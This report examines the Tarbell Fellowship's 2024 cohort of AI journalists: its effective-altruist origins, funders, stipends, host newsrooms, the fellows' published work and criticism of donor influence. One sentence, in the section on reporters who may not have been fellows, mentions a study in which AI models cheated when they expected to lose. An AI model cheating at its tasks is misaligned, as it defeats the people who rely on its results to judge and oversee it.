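# The Tarbell Fellowship's 2024 Cohort: Its Members, Money, Newsrooms and Critics

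## How the fellowship began and why it turned to AI, 2021 to 2023

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year programme that trains journalists to cover artificial intelligence and pays them a stipend during a newsroom placement of about nine months. A nonprofit, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, runs it alongside reporting grants, residencies for senior writers and a publication called Transformer. Much of the money comes from donors who worry about what advanced AI might do. The 2024 fellows were the programme's second cohort, and the first that its organisers recruited specifically to cover AI. The fellowship is named after Ida Tarbell, the American reporter whose history of Standard Oil ran in *McClure's* magazine from 1902 to 1904 and exposed how John D. Rockefeller's company had crushed its competitors.

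The fellowship began at Training for Good, a small charity that grew out of the effective altruism movement and had no particular connection to journalism. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out where a donation or a career will do the most good, and act on the answer. Their usual causes are global poverty, factory farming and existential risks, meaning events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many of them rank AI first among those risks, so they fund and work on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophe.

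### A charity for careers that are hard to enter

Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit that helps people start charities, incubated five in 2021, including Training for Good. The incubator's funders gave the five charities $537,000 in total. They included Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Cillian Crosson, a graduate of the incubator's programme, co-founded Training for Good. He later started the Tarbell Fellowship and was still running it in 2025.

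Training for Good spent its first year trying out programmes. It taught salary negotiation, ran a course for would-be grantmakers, coached leaders of effective altruist organisations and had ten teams critique important ideas within the movement. Late in 2022, it announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it had dropped six of its roughly seven programmes. One was the negotiation course, which its 35 participants had liked. The charity said it could not tell whether the course had done any good on balance, because better-paid employees might stay in their jobs when they could be doing something more useful.

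Training for Good kept one programme, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Twelve people started in June 2022 with eight weeks of seminars and a week in Brussels, and about half then spent four months at European think tanks. Training for Good gave the number placed as seven at the top of its post and six further down, and similar inconsistencies in counting recur in the Tarbell documents. The charity thought the fellowship was far more valuable than everything else it had tried, and wanted to see whether the same design would work in other careers.

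The design rested on the theory that some careers give people unusual influence over large problems, yet talented and altruistic people stay out of them, often because there is no clear way in. Training alone would not solve this, because graduates would still need someone to offer them a first job. A stipend and a placement would help more, because the newcomer could afford to take a junior post and the host organisation would get extra help at little or no cost. If the placement went well, it might lead to a permanent job. Putting people directly into careers also left fewer steps between the charity's spending and any result. The charity expected to know within about six months whether a programme was working, because by then it could see whether fellows were getting job offers.

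Training for Good also argued that effective altruists should try a wider range of careers, because each extra person adds less when many enter the same few, and because nobody knows for sure which careers will turn out best. The charity thought policy and journalism were both short of effective altruists and hard to break into.

Before the programme had any fellows, its rationale included the hope that journalists would encourage the adoption of good policies, hold powerful people to account in public, and inspire readers to take specific actions. Holding the powerful to account is a normal part of journalism, but the other two aims are closer to advocacy.

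Training for Good believed it could do this well without expertise in the careers themselves, because the work consisted mainly of spotting openings, making agreements with hosts and vetting candidates. In practice, it brought in that expertise by recruiting mentors with experience at the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, the BBC and Vox's Future Perfect, and by the end of 2023 the Tarbell team included Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at the *Economist*.

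### The first call and the 2023 fellows

Crosson had opened applications for the journalism programme on 2 September 2022. In *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)*, posted as Cillian_ (2022), he invited journalists with up to five years' experience to spend a year covering subjects that could affect billions of people, such as global poverty and existential risks. Training for Good added animal welfare to these examples in its post later that autumn. Crosson did not mention AI, although many readers of the forum where he posted would have taken "existential risks" to include it.

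Fellows would receive a stipend of up to $50,000, a mentor, weekly training sessions and a fortnight in Oxford in March 2023, after which they would mostly work remotely. Although placement was the programme's whole justification, Training for Good did not list a newsroom placement among the first edition's benefits. Fellows could use the stipend to support a spell at a major publication or independent freelance work.

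More than 950 people applied, and the charity expected to take up to ten. It is unclear how many it took, because its own accounts differ. When the Tarbell Fellowship advertised for the next cohort in 2023, it said it had selected seven fellows but listed destinations for only five: three at *TIME*, one at the news outlet Coda and one freelancing with the *New Yorker*. A few months later, in a funding appeal on the charity crowdfunding site Manifund, Tarbell reported selecting "5 full-time fellows" from the same pool and gave the same breakdown.

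The most likely explanation for the two figures is that five counts only full-time fellows and the other two of the seven were part-time. In a 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center again limited its career statistics to "full-time fellowship alumni", which suggests that it has also had fellows who weren't full-time. Early departures are a less likely explanation, because both figures count people selected rather than people who finished. But none of these documents mentions a part-time fellow in 2023, so the part-time explanation remains a guess. Five is the number to use for placements. On either count, fewer than 1% of applicants were selected.

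In the Manifund appeal Tarbell also described what four of the five did next, using first names only.

- Anna took a job at *TIME* and expected to cover global development.
- Mathias went to Semafor, a news site, and expected to cover nuclear policy and national security.
- Will received philanthropic funding to go on reporting, on risks from AI.
- Yasmin had a *New Yorker* article on intimate partner violence on the way.

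By the charity's own standard this was a good result. It had wanted people to move into journalism jobs within months, and two of the five had done so at well-known outlets. But Training for Good had also said that it would estimate its impact by subtracting what a fellow would have achieved anyway, and the appeal is weaker on that measure. Tarbell credited Yasmin Rafiei with a 2022 investigation of nursing homes that was "likely to result in major legislative change". The *New Yorker* published that investigation, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Yasmin Rafiei* profile, and the fellowship did not start until March 2023. The stipend may well have given her time for the next article, but she had reached the magazine before Tarbell paid her anything.

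Will is Will Henshall, whom TIME described in late 2023, on its author page *Will Henshall*, as an editorial fellow covering technology with a focus on AI. His article "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI", which TIME dates to 21 March 2024, is on the Tarbell Center's list of stories that it is proud to have supported. Tarbell did not plan to start the 2024 fellows' placements until July 2024, so the article's date does not place him in that cohort. Henshall left journalism that July and, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page *Will Henshall*, joined the grantmaker's AI governance and policy team. Open Philanthropy was by then one of the fellowship's funders.

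Of the four people whose next steps Tarbell described, only Henshall was going on to cover AI, with donor funding and for less than a year. This was consistent with the 2022 call, which had asked for people who would cover poverty and nuclear war as readily as AI, but it shows that a call this broad was likely to produce little AI coverage.

### The turn to AI

The fellowship later narrowed its brief to AI. The call for the 2024 cohort, which Ogar (2023) listed on the website Opportunity Desk on 4 September 2023 in *Tarbell Fellowship Program 2024 for Early-career Journalists (up to $50,000)*, sought journalists interested in "emerging technologies, especially artificial intelligence". In its Manifund appeal a few months later, Tarbell said that in 2024 it would support only fellows covering AI.

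In the 2023 call, the organisers said they considered AI one of the main challenges of the century and thought it could pose a catastrophic risk. They thought researchers might lose control of advanced systems, malicious actors might turn them into weapons, and large amounts of persuasive misinformation might undermine democracy. They believed these dangers got far less attention than they deserved, and that journalism as a career was "neglected by those interested in reducing risks from advanced AI". This repeated the 2022 argument about underused careers, but applied it to AI alone instead of several causes.

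In a job advertisement at the end of 2023, Training for Good estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on catastrophic risks from AI. On a 2024 donation page, Tarbell estimated that there were only a few dozen full-time AI reporters. These estimates of how neglected the field was are rough, and both come from documents meant to attract applicants or donations. But if they are even roughly right, five extra reporters would make a visible difference to coverage of AI, though not to coverage of poverty or politics.

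The aims changed too. In 2022 Training for Good had talked about good policies in general. Now the fellowship wanted to build a community of expert journalists who would turn public debate towards the most important AI risks, get people to engage with particular policies and safety standards, and hold the large AI companies to account. This goes further than informing the public about AI, and it assumes some prior agreement about which risks are important. In the same call, the fellowship asked for open-minded applicants who wanted to get at the truth of a story even when it conflicted with their beliefs. It did not require them to be worried about AI, whereas in the call for 2025 it described its ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks".

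On a later donation page, the Tarbell Center made a broader case to readers outside the effective altruism movement than it had in its 2023 call. It listed deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and AI-enabled scams alongside pandemics, cyberattacks and human extinction, and argued that society needs independent reporting to make decisions about all of them. The different audiences probably explain some of the difference, since the 2023 call was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers were more familiar with catastrophic risk.

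The organisers did not explain why they dropped the other causes. The case for AI journalism did not make reporting on global poverty or animal welfare any less valuable than it had been in 2022. Several things probably contributed to the decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first call and the second, and AI became a major news story. Training for Good already believed in doing fewer things, and the policy fellowship it regarded as its great success dealt with emerging technology, especially AI. The redesigned journalism programme was much like that fellowship, with an eight-week course on AI followed by a placement, which was now included for every fellow.

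Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists two donors in 2023: the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the effective altruism movement, and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. In September 2023, while the new call was circulating, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* grant page lists the grant under building a community focused on global catastrophic risks, and describes the programme in almost the same words as the call. The similar timing and wording make it plausible that the funder's priorities and the programme's narrower brief were connected, but they don't show whether the organisers narrowed the programme to suit the funder or the funder backed a change the organisers had already decided to make.

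### From Training for Good to the Tarbell Center

Training for Good was meanwhile splitting into its two main programmes. At the end of 2023 it advertised for a director of the Talos Institute, a new organisation that would take over the EU Tech Policy Fellowship in 2024. Crosson stayed with the journalism programme.

Tarbell took longer to become a separate legal entity. When it published its 2024 donation page, it was still operating under the name Training for Good, through a fiscal sponsorship with the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations for a project that has no tax-exempt status itself. The page already listed 2024 placements at *MIT Technology Review*, *The Information* and *TIME*, so Tarbell had found newsrooms for its second cohort before it became legally independent.

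The new name was in use by the recruitment round that closed on 28 February 2025, which the listing site Funds for Individuals posted as a *Request for Applications* from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The donation page for the Center's 2025 fundraiser describes the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc. as an independent American public charity. The separation therefore happened between the 2024 placements and that fundraiser. The Center dates Tarbell's launch to 2022, counting from Crosson's first call for applications, about six months before any fellow started.

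## Choosing, paying and placing the 2024 fellows

Applications for the 2024 cohort closed on 5 November 2023, but the organisers gave different dates for the fellowship itself. One notice, preserved in Wavuti's *Tarbell Fellowship for early-career journalists* (2023), gave January to December 2024. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they gave March 2024 to March 2025, "with some flexibility". When Tarbell later appealed for money on Manifund, it planned to choose the fellows in early January and settle their placements by March. The fellows would take an online course from March to May, spend 17 to 28 June in Oxford, and work in a newsroom from July 2024 to March 2025.

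The start of this timetable seems to have held. Lynette Bye writes on her website's *AI Journalist* page that she received the fellowship at the start of 2024. Kevin Frazier (2025), a law professor, says his fellowship at Lawfare, a site about law and national security, began that summer. It is harder to tell whether everyone finished in March 2025. In its 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center mentioned that some alumni had accepted Tarbell-funded 12-month extensions at their host newsrooms, but it did not say which cohort they were in.

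### Applying and training

The application form took about an hour. Applicants sent a CV, short essays on their suitability and one to three writing samples of 500 to 2,000 words. In July 2024, Tarbell advertised for a fellowship manager who would review applications, grade the writing samples without knowing who wrote them, and interview the most promising candidates. The advertisement described future duties, so it is good but indirect evidence of how Tarbell had chosen the 2024 fellows a few months earlier.

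The fellowship's call for applications put a deep interest in AI first among its criteria. The organisers expected many fellows to come from technology journalism, machine learning research or AI governance. Newsroom experience, including at a student newspaper, would help, but they said they would "prioritise potential over experience".

At least two of the people they chose fit that description. Rocket Drew had worked at MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers, before becoming a Tarbell fellow at The Information, according to his staff profile there. Frazier had clerked for the chief justice of Montana and was teaching law in Miami, and in 2023 he had become a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI. Two people can't represent a whole cohort, but such ties are to be expected when a programme values knowledge of AI over newsroom experience, because many of the people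 with that knowledge acquired it at organisations that study AI's risks or its effects on society.

The eight-week remote course was to take about ten hours a week. Fellows would attend lectures by AI experts, do the reading and complete writing assignments on how AI systems work and how governments might regulate them. In the July advertisement, Tarbell described a ten-week course, so it may have lengthened the course for this cohort or been describing the next cohort's. The Oxford summit was to be two weeks of speakers, workshops and networking, partly in London, with travel and accommodation paid. Tarbell called the summit "annual" when recruiting staff that July, just after the planned dates, which suggests it went ahead.

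Two other plans for 2024 probably did not get as far. Tarbell had wanted to hold a three-day conference in Oxford for 30 to 50 journalists, and to pilot Tarbell Voices, a six-month scheme that would give 10 to 20 writers training and editing but no newsroom placement. By July neither was on its list of programmes, and organising an annual conference was now a possible task for a new member of staff.

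### Seven fellows or eight

Tarbell had planned for five fellows. It estimated a 60% chance that, five years later, at least one of them would be working at a major newsroom and devoting at least a fifth of their writing to AI.

It ended up taking more than five fellows. Bye writes that she was one of eight, chosen from more than 500 applicants. The Washington Examiner's critical late-2025 article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, puts the 2024 cohort at seven and the 2025 cohort at 16.

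Both figures could be right. Bye was describing the group Tarbell selected, and someone may have dropped out before the placements began. The Examiner may also have left out a fellow without a host newsroom. Tarbell named six hosts in July 2024. On her page, Bye mentions no host and directs readers to her Substack newsletter for links to her work. If she was not at any of the six, there were at least seven fellows, and there could easily have been more, because one outlet can take several, as *TIME* did with three the year before.

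In September 2025 the Tarbell Center claimed 25 fellowship placements across all its cohorts. Subtracting 16 for 2025 and the four newsroom placements of 2023 leaves five for 2024, fewer than the number of hosts Tarbell had named. The Center may have counted only outlets it considered "leading", or some of the 2025 fellows may not have started work, so the total doesn't settle how many fellows took part in 2024. Tarbell probably selected eight people, of whom seven or eight took part.

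The size of the applicant pool is also uncertain. In the July advertisement, Tarbell said that the new manager would choose fellows from "an initial pool of >1,000 candidates", about twice Bye's figure. But that manager was due to start in September 2024, long after Tarbell had chosen this cohort, so the number more likely refers to the next round. This report therefore uses Bye's figure, which implies that Tarbell accepted fewer than 2% of applicants and that applications had fallen from at least 950 in the first year. A fall would make sense, since the second call was much narrower.

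### Which grants could have paid for them

Open Philanthropy recommended the most important grant, to Training for Good, in September 2023, before the fellows had applied. It first listed the amount as $575,000. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, now lists the same grant at $999,000 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. Only part of the grant was for the 2024 fellows. It also covered the general costs of Training for Good, which was then spending more than $1 million a year, and allowed one fellow from the first cohort to stay longer.

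The note gives the date the amount changed, but not the date of any payment. If Open Philanthropy added the extra $424,000 in early 2024, the money could have paid for the growth from five fellows to seven or eight. If it added the money only when the listing changed, the placements had about a month left, and most of the money must have gone on something else.

The increase is close to the $405,000 shortfall that Tarbell reported in its Manifund appeal around the end of 2023, though that may be a coincidence. The shortfall included $32,000 for Tarbell Voices, $65,000 for the Oxford conference, and about $305,000 for operating expenses and the part of the fellowship's budget that Tarbell had not yet raised. So the fellowship was only partly funded at that point, even for the five people then planned.

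Smaller donors may have helped to fill the gap. The Civic Tech Field Guide's entry on the Tarbell Center lists the following donors for 2023 and 2024, besides Open Philanthropy, without amounts:

- the EA Infrastructure Fund (2023)
- the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation (2023 and 2024)
- ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander (2024)
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (2024)
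- Hazel Browne (2024)
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2024)
- the Future of Life Institute (2024)

Any of the first five could have helped fund this cohort. ACX Grants is perhaps the least likely, because Tarbell had suggested in its appeal that ACX might want to pay for Tarbell Voices.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Tarbell $150,000 for Tarbell Grants, according to its page on the grant, and its *2024 Grants* page gives the same purpose. Tarbell Grants is separate from the fellowship and pays established journalists to report particular stories, so the institute did not pay for the fellows.

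Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his donations, probably came too late to matter much. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $520,000 for "general support of Tarbell Fellowship" after a round held in the second half of 2024, when most of the fellows were already in their newsrooms. Tarbell also received an $816,000 grant in November 2024, four months into the placements. Either sum could have covered the last few months of stipends, but Tarbell was also paying for residencies for two senior journalists, Shakeel Hashim and Nathaniel Popper, and in July it had advertised three staff jobs with combined salaries of $205,000 to $300,000 a year.

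The September 2023 grant is the likely main source, because it is the only large grant that names the fellowship as its purpose and clearly predates the placements. Bye's disclosure is consistent with this, since it says Open Philanthropy funds the fellowship "in part" and mentions no other donor.

### What the stipends cost

In its call for applications, the fellowship offered fellows up to $50,000 each "for the duration of their placement" and expected to pay between $35,000 and $50,000, depending on where they lived and their personal circumstances. Payments to seven or eight fellows would total between $245,000 and $400,000.

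The total cost would be lower if $50,000 was an annual rate. In the Manifund appeal, Tarbell offered "up to $50,000 pro rata", meaning in proportion to the time worked. Nine months' pay at that rate would be $37,500. The table gives the total for each case.

| Fellows | $35,000 each | $50,000 each | Nine months at $35,000 a year | Nine months at $50,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (the plan) | $175,000 | $250,000 | $131,250 | $187,500 |
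| 7 | $245,000 | $350,000 | $183,750 | $262,500 |
| 8 | $280,000 | $400,000 | $210,000 | $300,000 |

The higher estimates are more likely because the call, which was the offer applicants saw, tied the whole sum to the placement. Tarbell's call for 2025 did the same, again offering up to $50,000 for nine months. "Pro rata" may only have meant that people on shorter or part-time placements would get less. That could have applied to Frazier, who lists his professorship and Lawfare fellowship as concurrent but does not give his hours or pay.

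Under the terms of the call, the stipend covered the placement but not the months before it, so a fellow who started the course in March would have had to live on something else until July. Ten hours of remote study a week leaves room for a job, but the arrangement would still have been easier for people with savings or flexible work.

### The newsrooms

In July 2024 Tarbell said it had placed fellows at six outlets:

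- *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine about technology owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- *TIME*
- Lawfare
- The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology business
- Euractiv, which covers European Union policy
- Ars Technica, a technology news site

Elsewhere, the same advertisement lists only the first five. Ars Technica is therefore the least certain name on the list, although "successfully placed" is a clear claim.

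Tarbell named the newsrooms but did not say who was placed in each. It is fairly safe to match Drew with The Information and Frazier with Lawfare. One of Drew's early articles for The Information describes how podcasts had become a battleground for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, so he was there before the November 2024 election. Frazier's dates at Lawfare also fit, and his IVN author page, *Kevin Frazier*, which has an article from that same month, describes him as a Tarbell fellow.

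The *Guardian*, Bloomberg and The Verge were hosts in 2025, although people often credit the 2024 cohort with placements there. The fellowship listed The Verge as a 2025 host while recruiting that year's cohort, and *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) includes Bloomberg and the *Guardian* among the 2025 hosts. Neither of those two was on Tarbell's list in July 2024 or among the 12 hosts in its call for 2025. Tarbell is unlikely to have left them out while trying to attract applicants if they had already agreed to take fellows. None of the identifiable 2024 fellows worked at any of the three.

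The mistake is easy to make because the Tarbell Center's 2025 fundraiser listed Drew at The Information next to Aisha Down at the *Guardian* as examples of its placements, without giving a cohort for either. Bloomberg is also connected to Tarbell's work in 2024, because Popper joined it as an editor after his six-month residency. But Popper, a former *New York Times* technology correspondent, was on a different programme, and Bloomberg was not his placement.

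Five of the six 2024 hosts, all except Ars Technica, were also on the list for 2025, so a fellow's newsroom often doesn't identify their cohort. A Tarbell fellow at *TIME*, for example, could belong to any of the first three cohorts.

### How a placement works

Tarbell finds newsrooms for its fellows by introducing them to outlets that might want them and arranging interviews, so an outlet can turn a candidate down. Tarbell described the matching as "relatively bespoke", based on the fellow's skills and the outlet's needs. It expected fellows to write mainly about AI, probably on a technology or politics desk.

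Tarbell also supplies the stipend, but it is less clear whether it pays the fellows directly. A job it advertised in July 2024 involved "coordinating with placement organisations and grant recipients" on outgoing grants, so Tarbell may have sent some stipends through the hosts.

The host's editors then decide what the fellow publishes. Crosson told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that fellows and their host newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". Bye, who belonged to the earlier cohort, likewise writes that neither Tarbell nor Open Philanthropy has any editorial control over her work. Even the Examiner's article, which is hostile to the arrangement, accepts that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as anything else the host publishes.

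This editorial firewall covers individual stories, but not the decisions Tarbell makes before a fellow writes anything. Tarbell chose the fellows, taught them about AI, decided which outlets to approach and set the subject they would mostly cover. An editor at *TIME* could reject any pitch from a Tarbell fellow, but could not have used the stipend to hire a housing reporter instead.

The firewall also works differently for fellows without an ordinary newsroom job. Frazier made podcasts and wrote essays for Lawfare on how new technology affects individual liberty while employed as a law professor. Bye publishes partly through her own newsletter. When an outlet buys a freelancer's article, an editor reviews it, but a newsletter writer is usually her own editor, and readers depend on her to disclose who pays her. Bye does so on her website.

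## What the fellows published and where they went next

Public profiles identify five of the seven or eight fellows: Kevin Frazier at Lawfare, Rocket Drew at The Information, Tharin Pillay at *TIME*, Scott J Mulligan at *MIT Technology Review*, and Lynette Bye, whose profile names no host newsroom. Tarbell did not say whom it had placed at Euractiv or Ars Technica. The five fellows' subjects ranged from lawsuits between billionaires to chatbots that play Pokémon. One used his fellowship to argue that governments should prioritize research on AI over regulating it.

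### Frazier's case for research before rules

Lawfare published Frazier's paper, "Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations", in the Digital Social Contract series. He discussed it with Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and senior editor at the site, in the Lawfare podcast episode *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research*. At the time, Frazier also co-directed the Center for Law and AI Risk, so he thought the risks were real.

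Frazier said AI regulation was still at an early stage, and that much of it was under-theorised and under-enforced. A rule is under-theorised when the people who wrote it had no clear account of which harm it would prevent, or how. He proposed more targeted research into the specific risks of AI models. He also thought international institutions could bring experts together and give their findings legitimacy they might otherwise lack. That seems plausible, since other governments might suspect a national body of protecting its own country's companies.

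Frazier compared this with research on risk in the car industry. The comparison helps his case in one way, because once researchers knew how people were dying in crashes, regulators could require specific measures, such as seat belts, and check whether deaths fell. A general instruction to build safe cars would have achieved much less.

But the comparison is also weak because cars were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year by the 1960s, which gave researchers plenty of crashes to study. Nobody has such a record for the catastrophes that most worry Tarbell's donors, and people who think the first one could be irreversible won't want to wait for the data. Frazier could reply that ignorance is just as much a problem for regulators, who may write rules against the wrong danger and then find them hard to repeal. The strength of that reply depends largely on whether researchers can learn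 enough from testing models before anything goes badly wrong.

Research alone does not fix weak enforcement, which was half of Frazier's complaint. The companies also control the most advanced models, so outside researchers may need a law to get proper access to them. In that case, at least one regulation would have to come before the research.

The paper only partly fits Tarbell's stated aim of getting people to engage with policy proposals and safety standards. An international research effort is a policy proposal, and AI safety donors already pay for a lot of research on risk. But Frazier was asking governments to give binding rules a lower priority, and a funder that wanted a campaign for safety standards would be unlikely to commission that. Because he disagreed about what to do about the risks and in what order, the paper doesn't show how Tarbell would have treated a fellow who thought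 the risks were nonsense.

Frazier has since argued more openly against some kinds of regulation. He now directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law and is a senior editor at Lawfare, according to Lawfare's author page. The list of his press appearances in the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media* shows how busy he was in December 2025, after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws:

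- In the *Dallas Morning News*, he argued that AI governance belongs to Congress and not the states.
- In the *Regulatory Review*, he proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try things out under supervision, to keep conflicting state laws from stifling innovation.
- In the *Fulcrum*, he warned against "panic policies", because proposals made in a panic tend to be bad ones.

On 20 December the *Washington Examiner* quoted him on the drawbacks of fighting over regulation in 50 states. Earlier that month, the paper had warned that Tarbell's donors were paying for coverage that amplified their fears about AI.

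### Court cases and robots at The Information

Drew's work was mostly business news. Several of the articles on his profile at The Information are about the legal fight between OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later sued it. Drew had studied computer science and economics at Brown University, where he also wrote about politics for a student publication. He had also worked at the trading firm Jane Street and the AI safety programme MATS.

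In one, Drew reported that Musk had talked with Mark Zuckerberg about a bid for OpenAI. The story came from the litigation, in which Zuckerberg's company, Meta, was arguing that it should not have to hand over documents about those conversations. In another, he reported that a judge had let OpenAI's countersuit against Musk proceed and had dismissed some of Musk's complaints. Neither story fits a campaign against OpenAI very well, since the ruling partly favoured the company.

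He also reported that OpenAI would back Merge Labs, a rival to Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink. He and a colleague, Alex Perry, wrote about the human operators behind many robots. That story criticises the industry for exaggerating what machines can do, whereas many AI safety advocates worry that machines will soon be able to do too much.

Drew's placement was due to end in March 2025, but Tarbell probably extended it. His profile lists a story about the countersuit OpenAI filed that April and still describes him as a Tarbell fellow.

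### Pokémon, chatbots and minds at TIME

Pillay seems to have stayed even longer. His TIME author page describes him as an editorial fellow "currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship" and lists articles up to June 2026. He is much more likely to have joined in 2024 and had his placement extended than to have started with the 2025 cohort, whose placements were to run from September 2025 to May 2026. The page counts 46 articles, only 15 of them dated 23 October 2025 or later, so if he had started with the 2025 fellows, he would have had to write the other 31 in less than two months. The Tarbell Fellowship told applicants for 2025 that it was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months, and an extension on similar terms would fit his dates.

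Of those 15 articles, which one fellow wrote during an extended placement, 14 are about AI. The other is an interview with Neal Mohan, the head of YouTube. About six deal with minds, feelings or people's attachment to chatbots, including one on why experts can't agree on whether AI has a mind and another on what happens when a company retires someone's favourite chatbot. None of the headlines mentions extinction or loss of control.

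A few of the pieces show the range of evidence he used.

- In October 2025 he covered the GUARD Act, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would bar minors from using AI chatbots.
- In November he wrote about the AI Village, an experiment in which the nonprofit Sage set models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to work, sometimes together and sometimes in competition.
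- In January 2026 he used a children's game from the 1990s to examine what advanced models still could not do. They were bad at Pokémon.

The bill is the only one of the three obviously connected to regulation, and it concerns children's use of chatbots, which worries many people with no ties to effective altruism. Pillay also covered a *TIME* dinner at which Ralph Lauren and Microsoft discussed AI in fashion, and wrote about AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's start-up. In February 2026 he asked whether people could trust the companies building emotionally intelligent AI, the closest he came in these months to the critical coverage that Tarbell's opponents complain about.

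### Mulligan and Bye

Mulligan has left journalism for venture capital. AI Frontiers' *Scott J Mulligan* describes him as an early-stage investor at Rainfall Ventures who was previously an AI reporter at *MIT Technology Review* through the fellowship. In May 2025, about two months after the 2024 placements were due to end, he wrote an article for AI Frontiers on a proposal by American lawmakers to check where advanced AI chips end up, because smugglers were getting round export controls. AI safety researchers care about this because a government that can't locate the chips will struggle to control who trains powerful models. It matters just as much to people whose main concern is competition with China.

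Bye's fellowship is harder to follow. She names no host newsroom, possibly because she wrote for Transformer, the publication that Tarbell runs. Her funding disclosure says that Open Philanthropy partly funds both Transformer and the Tarbell Fellowship, and she would have little reason to mention Transformer unless she had written for it. If she did, Tarbell both funded her and published those articles, with no outside editor, although she says Tarbell has no control over her work.

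She is unusually open about other conflicts of interest. Her partner works at Google DeepMind, which an AI reporter has to cover. She also works as a coach and promises never to report on what clients tell her. By default she won't quote people by name from conversations at parties, or report what someone says "at house dinner" without asking first. These rules protect her friends and clients, and suggest how much her social life overlapped with her beat. A reporter in that position may hear about things early, but she won't be able to use some of what she hears.

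### What Tarbell chose to show donors

On its fundraising page, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism lists 12 stories that it is proud to have supported. Five appeared in outlets that hosted 2024 fellows, and one of those is Will Henshall's *TIME* article on safety testing, which came out before the placements began. That leaves four:

- *MIT Technology Review*'s "Power Hungry", on AI and energy
- *MIT Technology Review*'s "How to build a better AI benchmark"
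- *TIME*'s report on warnings that AI could one day engineer a pandemic
- The Information's report that attorneys general had reprimanded OpenAI over child safety

The Center does not distinguish fellows' stories from those it supported with grants, or say which cohort each fellow belonged to, so someone outside the 2024 cohort could have written any of the four stories.

The list shows a narrower range of Tarbell's journalism than Drew's and Pillay's author pages do. Most of the 12 stories are about harms, weapons, safety or companies avoiding regulators, although one is about people betting on AI gambling agents. A fundraiser picks stories its donors will think important. Critics who judge the fellows by that list will find more of a safety agenda than in the fellows' usual work.

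The Washington Examiner found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in fellows' articles, but it reviewed only the 2025 cohort. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, wrote for Semafor that some fellows' work had been positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. That description covers several years of fellows and fits what Drew and Pillay published, but Tani does not say which stories he meant.

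### Two reporters who may not have been fellows

Harry Booth and Jacob Wulff Wold both worked at 2024 host newsrooms and covered AI, but their profiles do not mention Tarbell, so neither can safely be counted as a fellow.

Booth's articles are closer to the usual concerns of AI safety than most of Pillay's. In February 2025, Booth wrote about a study in which AI models cheated when they expected to lose. The study suggested that a powerful new training technique might be risky. Earlier that month, he reported fears that France's AI summit was sidelining safety. He is now a reporter in the magazine's London bureau, according to TIME's *Harry Booth*, and was still writing about AI in July 2026.

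Some evidence suggests that Booth was not a fellow. Tani reported in December 2025 that *TIME* had taken four fellows over several years. Tarbell placed three there in 2023, and Pillay brings the total to four. Booth would be a fifth, though Tani may have missed someone.

Wulff Wold has the kind of background Tarbell was looking for. He has a master's degree in applied physics and worked on AI policy in Norway before joining Euractiv to cover AI, privacy and research, according to a speaker biography from Tech Europe. By November 2025 he had changed beats and was posting stories about the European Union's budget. On Bluesky he calls himself an economy reporter who sometimes covers tech.

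### Two ways of counting success

Before choosing the fellows, Tarbell estimated a 60% chance that "1/5 fellows (or more)" would be working in major newsrooms in five years. It defined a major newsroom as one with at least five million monthly readers, and would count a fellow only if at least 20% of their writing was about AI.

Only one of the five fellows then planned had to succeed for the prediction to come true. If each fellow had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.6, which makes *p* about 17%. Tarbell in effect gave a typical fellow that chance of still being on the beat at a large outlet. That is a modest expectation for a programme costing up to $50,000 per fellow in stipends alone, though perhaps a realistic one for journalism.

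The cohort then grew, which made the forecast ambiguous. If Tarbell meant that at least one fellow had to succeed, having eight fellows would raise the probability to about 77%, assuming each fellow's chance stayed the same. If it meant a fifth of the cohort, at least two of the eight would have to succeed, and the probability would fall to about 40%. The forecast's five-year period ends around the end of 2028 if it began with the appeal, or in 2030 if it began when the placements ended.

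The second measure counts jobs that alumni had already taken. In its 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism said that 42% of fellowship alumni had moved into journalism roles "at leading outlets". It did not define a leading outlet or require the alumni to cover AI, so a former fellow who reported on global development at *TIME* or had moved to an economics desk would count. A separate group included freelancers, alumni on Tarbell-funded extensions, and alumni who had left journalism.

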